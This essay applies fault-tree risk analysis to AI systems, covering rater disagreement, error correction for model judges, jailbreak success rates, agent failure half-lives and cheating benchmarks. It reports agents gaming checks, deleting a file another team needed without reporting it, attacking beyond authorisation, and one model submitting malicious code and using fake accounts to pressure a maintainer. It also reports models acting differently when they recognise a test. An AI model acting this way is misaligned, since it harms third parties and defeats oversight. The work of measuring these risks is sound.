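A pedestrian detector is wrong if it misses a pedestrian or reports one who isn't there, but a chat assistant's answer can be harder to score. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the assistant gives the standard maximum for healthy adults. That answer is useful to a reader with toothache but could injure one with liver disease, so an analyst who wants a rate of harmful answers has to decide how to count it.

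People dispute perception labels too. If a van hides all of a pedestrian except the feet, one labeller may draw a box around the person and another may not. Tanaka and colleagues left hidden objects out of their score, and a different rule would have given different error rates. But a camera on the other side of the van could settle whether somebody is there. A further check can also settle some questions about a language model's output, such as whether a sum is correct, but not whether a joke is hateful.

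Raters may disagree about an output because some make mistakes, because they hold different values, or because the harm depends on facts that aren't in the text. More careful rating helps only with the mistakes.

### What 104 raters made of 350 conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured how much people disagree about the safety of a chatbot's replies. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unacceptable answer, and had each of 123 US raters, from a range of age and ethnic groups, judge the last reply in every conversation. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Most similar projects collect three to five.

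Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Of the 36,400 overall ratings, about 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The expert chose unsafe and the majority safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The share of replies labelled unsafe was therefore about 26 percentage points higher for the expert than for the crowd, though both judged the same replies. The researchers had picked provocative conversations, so people would presumably disagree less about everyday ones.

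Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error. But random errors should mostly cancel out in a vote of 104 people, so a gap this large probably reflects different standards.

Raters' mistakes don't cancel out when most raters err in the same direction. People looking for something rare tend to miss it, and the rarer it is, the more often they miss it. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a fix on a medical labelling platform. They kept positives at 20% of the cases to be labelled and varied the share of positives among the examples used for feedback. Labellers missed fewer positives when the feedback examples were balanced. Finding harmful answers in chat logs is a harder version of this task, since perhaps one answer in 1,000 is harmful.

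### The same advice for different readers

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied harm that depends on the reader. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money modelled on Reddit posts. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

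The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the answering model up to five facts about the user along with the question. This didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the facts.

The researchers did not validate the scores against human ratings, and a language model told that a user is vulnerable might give almost any advice a lower score. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though its direction is hard to doubt.

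In a risk tree, the probability that an answer causes harm is an average over its readers, weighted by how common each kind of reader is. Suppose the paracetamol answer harms one in 10,000 healthy readers and one in 100 readers with liver disease, who make up 2% of the total. The average is about 3 in 10,000, and about two-thirds of the harm falls on readers with liver disease. An analyst can't determine the proportion of each kind of reader from the text of the answer.

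### When two ratings are both reasonable

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are clearly harmful, 70% are clearly harmless, and 20% could be either, depending on how the rating instructions are read. If raters must choose yes or no, a rater who marks all the ambiguous answers harmful reports a rate of 30%, while one who marks them all harmless reports 10%, and neither has made a mistake.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that yes-or-no ratings alone can't show how many outputs could reasonably be rated either way. They focus mainly on how to choose a model judge, a language model that rates another system's outputs in place of people. Evaluators usually pick the judge that agrees best with people's ratings.

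For 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, researchers asked several language models for a single rating and also for every rating that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely in how they chose a single rating when more than one seemed reasonable. When a model had rated a summary as not fluent, the chance that it also accepted "fluent" as reasonable ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The usual method ranks models by how well they agree with people's single ratings. In the toxicity task, the model ranked first by this method was about 30% less consistent with human decisions than the most consistent model, which the method ranked second from last.

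The human side of that comparison is partly hypothetical. The existing data contained only people's single ratings, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how people resolve doubt. Their suggested remedy, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. If yes-or-no ratings already exist, having people rate about 100 items both ways recovers most of the lost information. An event in a fault tree still has to occur or not, but the analyst can run the tree twice, once counting "maybe" answers as harmful and once not.

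### What an imperfect judge does to a small rate

Two figures describe how well a judge works. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it lets through. A judge that flags harmless answers adds them to the count:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The observed rate is

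0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0109

or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. Only about one flagged answer in 12 is harmful. A model that never gave a harmful answer would score 1.0%, so the judge could barely tell the two apart.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If 0.1% of posts violate policy, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts produces about as many false detections as real ones. Experts who reviewed the false detections found that most were borderline, so an inflated rate can still indicate a real problem.

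If the analyst knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is extremely sensitive to the specificity. The table applies the formula to the observed 1.089%, with sensitivity held at 90%.

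| Specificity the analyst assumes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points gives an impossible negative rate in one direction and double the true rate in the other. Sensitivity matters far less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

People would have to check about 38,000 harmless answers to measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both figures, and a way of dividing the human checks that shortens it. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, which magnifies any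 error in the observed rate fivefold.

When harms are rare, it takes less work to have people review only the answers the judge flags. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge in the example would flag about 1,090, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the reviewers confirm those 90 and reject the rest, dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100, without using the specificity. The analyst still needs enough known harmful answers to estimate the sensitivity, and the reviewers have to agree on borderline cases, where DICES found that people disagreed widely.

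### Measured errors of model judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that one model judge had flagged as harmful, all from attacks on four open models. People found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges were then tested on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip.

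That test was unusually hard because every response had already triggered one judge, and one of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The judges are also older models. The result is a good reason to distrust uncorrected success rates for attacks, but it doesn't show that judges do this badly on ordinary conversations.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a much better result. On 80 examples, model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But 80 examples are too few to establish the specificity that a rare harm requires. Even if all 80 had been harmless and a judge had passed every one, its false positive rate could still be 3.7%.

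The correction formula also assumes that a judge errs as often on the answers under test as on the answers used to calibrate it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge of agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Without memory, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses, or 4.5%. With memory, it wrongly flagged 112 of 678, or 16.5%. It flagged 34% of all responses from the agents with memory, while the human annotator found 21% unsafe. An analyst who corrected the 34% using the judge's error rates on the agents without memory would estimate that 32% were unsafe.

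Changing the judge can change whether missed violations or false alarms are more common. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and another did the opposite. For Fanar, one of the three, misses outnumbered false alarms by at least 14 to one unless the prompt included examples.

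Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this is

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

and by this formula even 1,000 such judges would be worth fewer than five.

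### Correcting towards one clinician or another

Sensitivity and specificity are defined against a reference, and someone has to choose that reference when people disagree about whether an output is harmful. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from each of 50 health conversations and gave the rest to four language models. A safe answer would acknowledge that something was missing. Two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 answers without knowing which model wrote them, and four judges, including GPT-5.5, rated the same answers.

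| Rater | Answers rated unsafe | GPT-5.5's sensitivity against this rater | GPT-5.5's specificity against this rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 48% | 29% (7 of 24) | 96% (25 of 26) |
| More lenient clinician | 30% | 40% (6 of 15) | 94% (33 of 35) |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | | |

Either clinician's ratings are enough to correct GPT-5.5's figure of 16%. The formula gives 48% with the stricter clinician as the reference and 30% with the more lenient one. In both cases it works perfectly, removing the judge's departures from the reference clinician's ratings, but it doesn't establish which clinician's standard is right.

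The clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers. Flaws in the test probably explain some of their disagreement. Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample could still be answered after the cut. The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges had accepted.

GPT-5.5 also rated its own answers leniently, judging 14% of them unsafe, while the other three judges averaged 30%. That difference is enough to move it from second place to third among the four models. Part of the gap exists because GPT-5.5 rated every model leniently, and the sample was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the rest.

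### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

A jailbreak is a way of wording or altering a request so that a model complies when it should refuse. Researchers report an attack success rate for jailbreaks, but this rate may not be usable directly as a probability in a risk tree. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that rates from different studies, or even from the same study, often measure different things.

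Chouldechova and colleagues examine one study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses to each request with its own method, selected the most promising and counted a success if that one worked, but it generated only one response per request with the rival. If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success, so the number of tries alone could account for much of the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model set to produce highly varied answers. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

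An analyst can't convert a success rate for many tries into a rate for a single try without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. In another of their experiments, making the model's output more random left the average success rate for a single try at around 20% in most settings, but raised the rate for 49 tries. This happened because more requests now had a small chance of success on each try, which became a large chance over many tries.

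The requests themselves may not be harmful. One set of 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The set also had ten requests about politics, and the researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They judged seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

Judge errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ in vulnerability. In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly.

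| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |

A single accuracy figure hides this, so they recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. They also ask researchers to define success before measuring it. For a risk tree, the definition has to include the number of attempts, because an attacker with 392 attempts poses a different demand from an attacker with one.

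### What to count instead

An analyst can avoid many disputes by defining the event more narrowly. A hospital that summarises discharge letters could replace "harmful summary" with "summary gives a different dose from the letter". Two pharmacists would nearly always agree on whether that had happened, and ordinary software could check many cases. But one vague event then becomes a long list of narrow ones, and the total omits any harm missing from the list. The tree therefore needs an allowance for unlisted harms, like the one Salay and colleagues included for crash patterns that nobody had thought of. This is manageable for a hospital tool, but the list for an open chat assistant would never be complete, and the allowance might be larger than the total for the listed harms.

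Where people's values differ, the analyst can calculate a separate rate for each group of raters and run the tree once for each. The two clinicians' rates differ by a factor of 1.6, which is small beside the thousandfold uncertainty about how many readers act on a wrong answer. The dispute needs settling only if the top event is intolerable at the stricter rate. Whoever sets the tolerable risk then has to decide whose standard applies, and collecting more ratings won't resolve that question. Separate rates also reveal harms that an average would hide. A reply that only 5% of raters find hateful may matter a great deal if those raters belong to the group it insults. But the groups have to be large enough to measure, and even DICES, which had an exceptional number of raters, had only 13 who were multiracial.

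Counting consequences instead of texts works best when the harm depends on facts about the reader. The hospital can count patients who received a wrong dose, and people agree on what counts as a wrong dose much as they agree on what counts as a road injury. But counting serious injuries is slow. At one every two years, as in the hospital example above, the hospital would wait about six years for three injuries, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times. It could get an answer sooner by counting all wrong doses that reached a patient, whether or not they did any damage. The developer of an open assistant seldom learns of either the injuries or the wrong doses. Counting consequences also doesn't help with a hateful joke, where the harm lies largely in reading it and people disagree about whether it is harm at all.

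## Counting exposure and failures for agents

A hospital can divide wrong doses by the number of letters, and BMW's engineers can divide missed pedestrians by encounters. In one example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in the same 1,000 encounters. Each encounter has a clear beginning and end. It is much less clear what to divide an agent's failures by, because an agent may work on one request for hours, take hundreds of actions and leave behind files that affect its next job.

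### Tokens, actions, tasks and deployments

The smallest possible unit to count is a token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. An action, such as running a command, is larger, and a whole task is larger still. The largest is a deployment, which is everything one version of the agent does for all its users until someone replaces that version.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task and produces 500 tokens per action, and one task in 1,000 ends in harm. That is one harm per 200,000 actions, or one per 100 million tokens. The rate per token sounds by far the safest, although all three rates describe the same agent.

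The choice of unit matters when failures cluster. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks, and in one of them the agent takes 50 forbidden actions. Counting actions gives 50 failures in 200,000, and a tester who treated them as independent would think the rate was known to within about 30%. Counting tasks gives one failure in 1,000, so the true rate could be between one in 40,000 and one in 180. Counting tasks reflects the uncertainty better, for the same reason that counting each of a detector's misses once can be better than counting every missed frame.

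A task also needs a definition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. By this definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem, is one long task.

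Even separate tasks may not be independent if agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the shared record of earlier work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

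An analyst who treated those 256 agents as 256 independent demands would badly underestimate the chance of dozens cheating at once. A team of agents that share a record is closer to a single demand, so 1,000 agents working in ten such teams may provide only about ten independent tests.

### A half-life for success

The simplest way to relate success to the length of a task is to assume that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

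success probability = exp(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. The agent has a half-life of 0.693 ÷ λ, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length squares the success probability, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this model fits METR's data about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. The data came from 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, this was 59 minutes.

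Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole. If so, the half-life determines the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon for p = half-life × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For an 80% success rate, this gives a task length of 0.32 times the half-life. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, or about 0.25 times its half-life, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

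High reliability shrinks the horizon drastically. For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, the 99.9% horizon is

36,000 × ln(0.999) ÷ ln(0.5) = 52 seconds

These are seconds of human work. METR stresses that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A half-life of 10 human hours means 0.069 failures per hour of human work. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it fails 0.35 times per hour of running time. An analyst who entered 0.069 in a tree built on clock hours would therefore understate the failure rate by a factor of five.

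### Doubts about the constant rate

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with the length of the task. In terms of the half-life, it is

success probability = 0.5^((t ÷ half-life)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k equals 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted that the rate probably isn't constant and put k at about 0.6 for most models.

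A lower k makes very long tasks look easier and very short ones look harder. For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours:

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 52 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

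The bottom row is nearly useless, although it is the one a safety engineer would want. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take a person about a second, so the last figure lies outside the data.

The data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fit seven models better than METR's and seven others worse, yet by Ord's account METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01%, and METR's enlarged suite has 228. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

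Time horizons at lower success rates are safer to use, but they also depend on the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative assumptions would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

Agents have improved a great deal. METR's latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a half-life of 40 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99.9% horizon of about three and a half minutes. At the current pace, that horizon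 would reach a work week in just under three years, or nearly five if k is 0.6.

### What a falling rate means

The curves compare tasks of different lengths and do not record when in a run the agent went wrong, so a k below 1 does not show that an agent five hours into a task has become safer. Hamilton leans towards that reading, suggesting that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, but also notes that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

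A mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern without any recovery. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 20 hours for half of the tasks and 2 hours for the rest. The average failure rate starts at 0.19 per hour and falls to 0.05 by the tenth hour, because most of the runs still going are on the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its chance of success varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. Two attempts at the same task would then both fail about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if attempts were independent, because retrying doesn't help on the tasks it always fails.

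Agents can also recover from mistakes, which a simple chain model leaves out. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and each has a 1% chance of being a mistake that would ruin the task if uncorrected. Without correction, the agent would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If it notices and fixes 99% of its mistakes, it would succeed 90% of the time. An analyst who counted every mistaken action as a failure would reject an agent that works quite well.

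In this example the failure rate is still constant, only 100 times lower. The rate changes during a task if agents become better or worse at correcting themselves as they go, and people may become better. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, though here too a mixture of more and less able people could explain the result.

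Mistakes can also build on one another. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, describes how a model can invent a fact that later steps use without any error signal. One early invented fact can make hundreds of later actions wrong, even if each was reasonable given what came before, so a failure rate per action would be hard to interpret.

For safety, it matters whether a correction comes before the damage. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, was removed from PyPI only after outside systems had installed it. Actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file without a backup, should therefore be counted separately. Ordinary software can log each one, which makes them a better unit of exposure than actions in general.

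### Task failure and harm

An agent can fail at its task without hurting anyone and can hurt someone while succeeding:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Frees disk space by deleting its own temporary files | Frees disk space by deleting a file another team needs |
| Task not completed | Repeats one step until it runs out of time | Can't reach its target and breaks into someone else's system |

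METR's time horizons describe how likely an agent is to complete a task, while a risk tree for harm needs the probability that the agent causes harm. Vinay describes agents that stall or repeat steps without ever finishing. Such an agent is often safe, and is dangerous only if somebody was depending on the result, as when the agent should shut down an overheating machine.

A more capable agent will fail less often, but it may do more harm. It can get around obstacles that would stop a weaker one, and users are likely to give it longer tasks and wider permissions. Greater capability doesn't always lead to more harm, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. By the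 formula BMW uses for its sensors, no failures in 100 runs would still give an estimated failure rate of about 1%.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether a task was completed. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. This would pass an automatic check but would not satisfy a user who wanted the work done.

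User reports show that agents cause harm in ordinary work, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reported incidents, of which a language model rated 3.4% severe and 40.7% negligible. We can't calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks those users gave their agents. People are also probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a misnamed file.

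### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times.

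Three kinds of behaviour count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, agents have to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
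|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. In 140 runs, a rate of 0.8% would be about one case of cheating.

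The average also gives every scenario the same weight. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats 4% of the time in each. If the scenario where the first model cheats is common at some company, the average could seriously underestimate how often it cheats there.

### From temptation to harm

These rates are conditional. Each scenario gives the agent an opportunity to cheat, whereas many real tasks may offer no shortcut worth taking. (Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test.) A cheating rate therefore belongs where BMW's formula for short-lived demands has the probability of the wrong response, with a separate estimate of how often the situation arises:

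harm rate = tasks per day × share of tasks with a temptation × probability of cheating × probability of harm

How often agents meet a tempting shortcut is unknown, and it affects the risk as much as their measured cheating rate does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, one task in 200 offers a tempting shortcut, and one cheat in 100 does serious damage. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate, the company would suffer serious damage about once every 250 days. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's, it would happen about every three days. If only one task in 20,000 offered a tempting shortcut, these intervals would be 100 times as long, and many companies would find even the worse model tolerable.

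A model's probability of cheating also varies with its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the basic instructions, models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes were therefore 15% of all attempts and 37% of all passes, and either figure could be reported as "the cheating rate". The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the models' overall propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. In four models, however, a stricter prompt sometimes increased cheating.

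Task difficulty also affects the failure rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and also chained tasks together to imitate longer work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. An analyst therefore can't safely apply a low rate from easy tests to work at the limit of an agent's ability, where people will often want to use it.

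To estimate how often temptations arise, a company could search its agents' logs for tasks that were impossible, lacked a needed permission or had a check the agent could edit. This search would miss kinds of temptation nobody had thought to look for. Human and model judges can both be unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to count by planting shortcuts whose use software can detect. A company could plant similar shortcuts in copies of its own tasks, though this would measure how agents respond to a temptation, not how often one arises naturally.

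It may be easier to remove opportunities to cheat than to count them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks completed. BMW took a similar approach when it limited its car's speed relative to the traffic beside it.

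## Whether test results carry over to use

An analyst who enters a measured failure rate in a tree assumes that the component will behave in use as it did in the test. An analyst who uses Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, assumes that an agent will take shortcuts in a company's own systems about as often as it did in the test scenarios.

A pedestrian detector's test results can fail to carry over to the road because the test images differ from what the camera sees there, or because engineers have tuned the detector to the test. Both problems affect language models too. A language model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason.

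### Track tests and held-back data

BMW's engineers re-enact the blocked-lane encounter on a test track because it is rare in ordinary driving. The staged encounters could easily be unrepresentative, for example if the obstacle were always at a convenient angle. Werling and colleagues use two kinds of track test to guard against this.

Sensor specialists list the conditions that might affect detection. Designed experiments then vary several of these conditions at once to show which ones do. These experiments can't supply a failure rate, because extreme conditions are far more common in them than in traffic. Suppose a sensor misses 4% of obstacles when the obstacle is sharply angled and the car is moving fast, and 0.1% otherwise. If an experiment tests every combination equally often, both conditions are present in a quarter of its runs, and the average miss rate is 1.1%. If both occur in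 only one of every 100 encounters on the road, the miss rate there is 0.14%.

To estimate the failure rate, the engineers stage 1,000 encounters drawn at random from a distribution fitted to fleet data. How well these encounters match real traffic depends on how complete the list of conditions is. In one of the paper's examples, the listed conditions explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as random noise. If part of that noise comes from an unlisted condition, such as dirt on the sensor, and sensors are dirtier on the road than on the track, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

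Over-fitting means a system has adapted to the examples used to develop it and does worse on new ones. A related problem can arise even if nobody trains on the test images. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 images and keep the best. If every version has a true miss rate of 5% for pedestrians, the best will appear to miss about 3.7% by luck alone. Werling and colleagues therefore require separate data for validation and recommend restricting the developers' access to that data.

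Field monitoring checks for both problems. In the paper's example, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every controlled stop that customers' cars make when a driver fails to take over. An unexpected cluster of stops could mean that the tests didn't match real road conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

A detector responds differently to a dummy and a real pedestrian only if they look different to its sensors. A language model likewise responds only to its input, but that input can contain clues that the model is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a task that resembles a well-known puzzle. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test.

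In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

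AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

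The model thought nobody would get hurt by its attacks, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment (failing to act as the developers intended), even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that uses a bad excuse in a test could use the same excuse in real work.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The disagreement matters for a risk tree because a test mixes two rates:

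observed rate = share of runs recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose an old model and a new model each misbehave in 10% of the runs they classify as real use and 1% of the runs they recognise as tests. The old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one recognises 80%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour observed in tests | 8.2% | 2.8% |
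| Misbehaviour in use, if the model takes it for real | 10% | 10% |

The new model looks about three times as safe, although neither model is safer than the other in use.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are open to the same doubt. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than for GPT-6 Astra. But the model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, 0.8%. It may well be the best behaved of the 20 models, but the score doesn't show how much of that behaviour would remain if the model treated every scenario as real.

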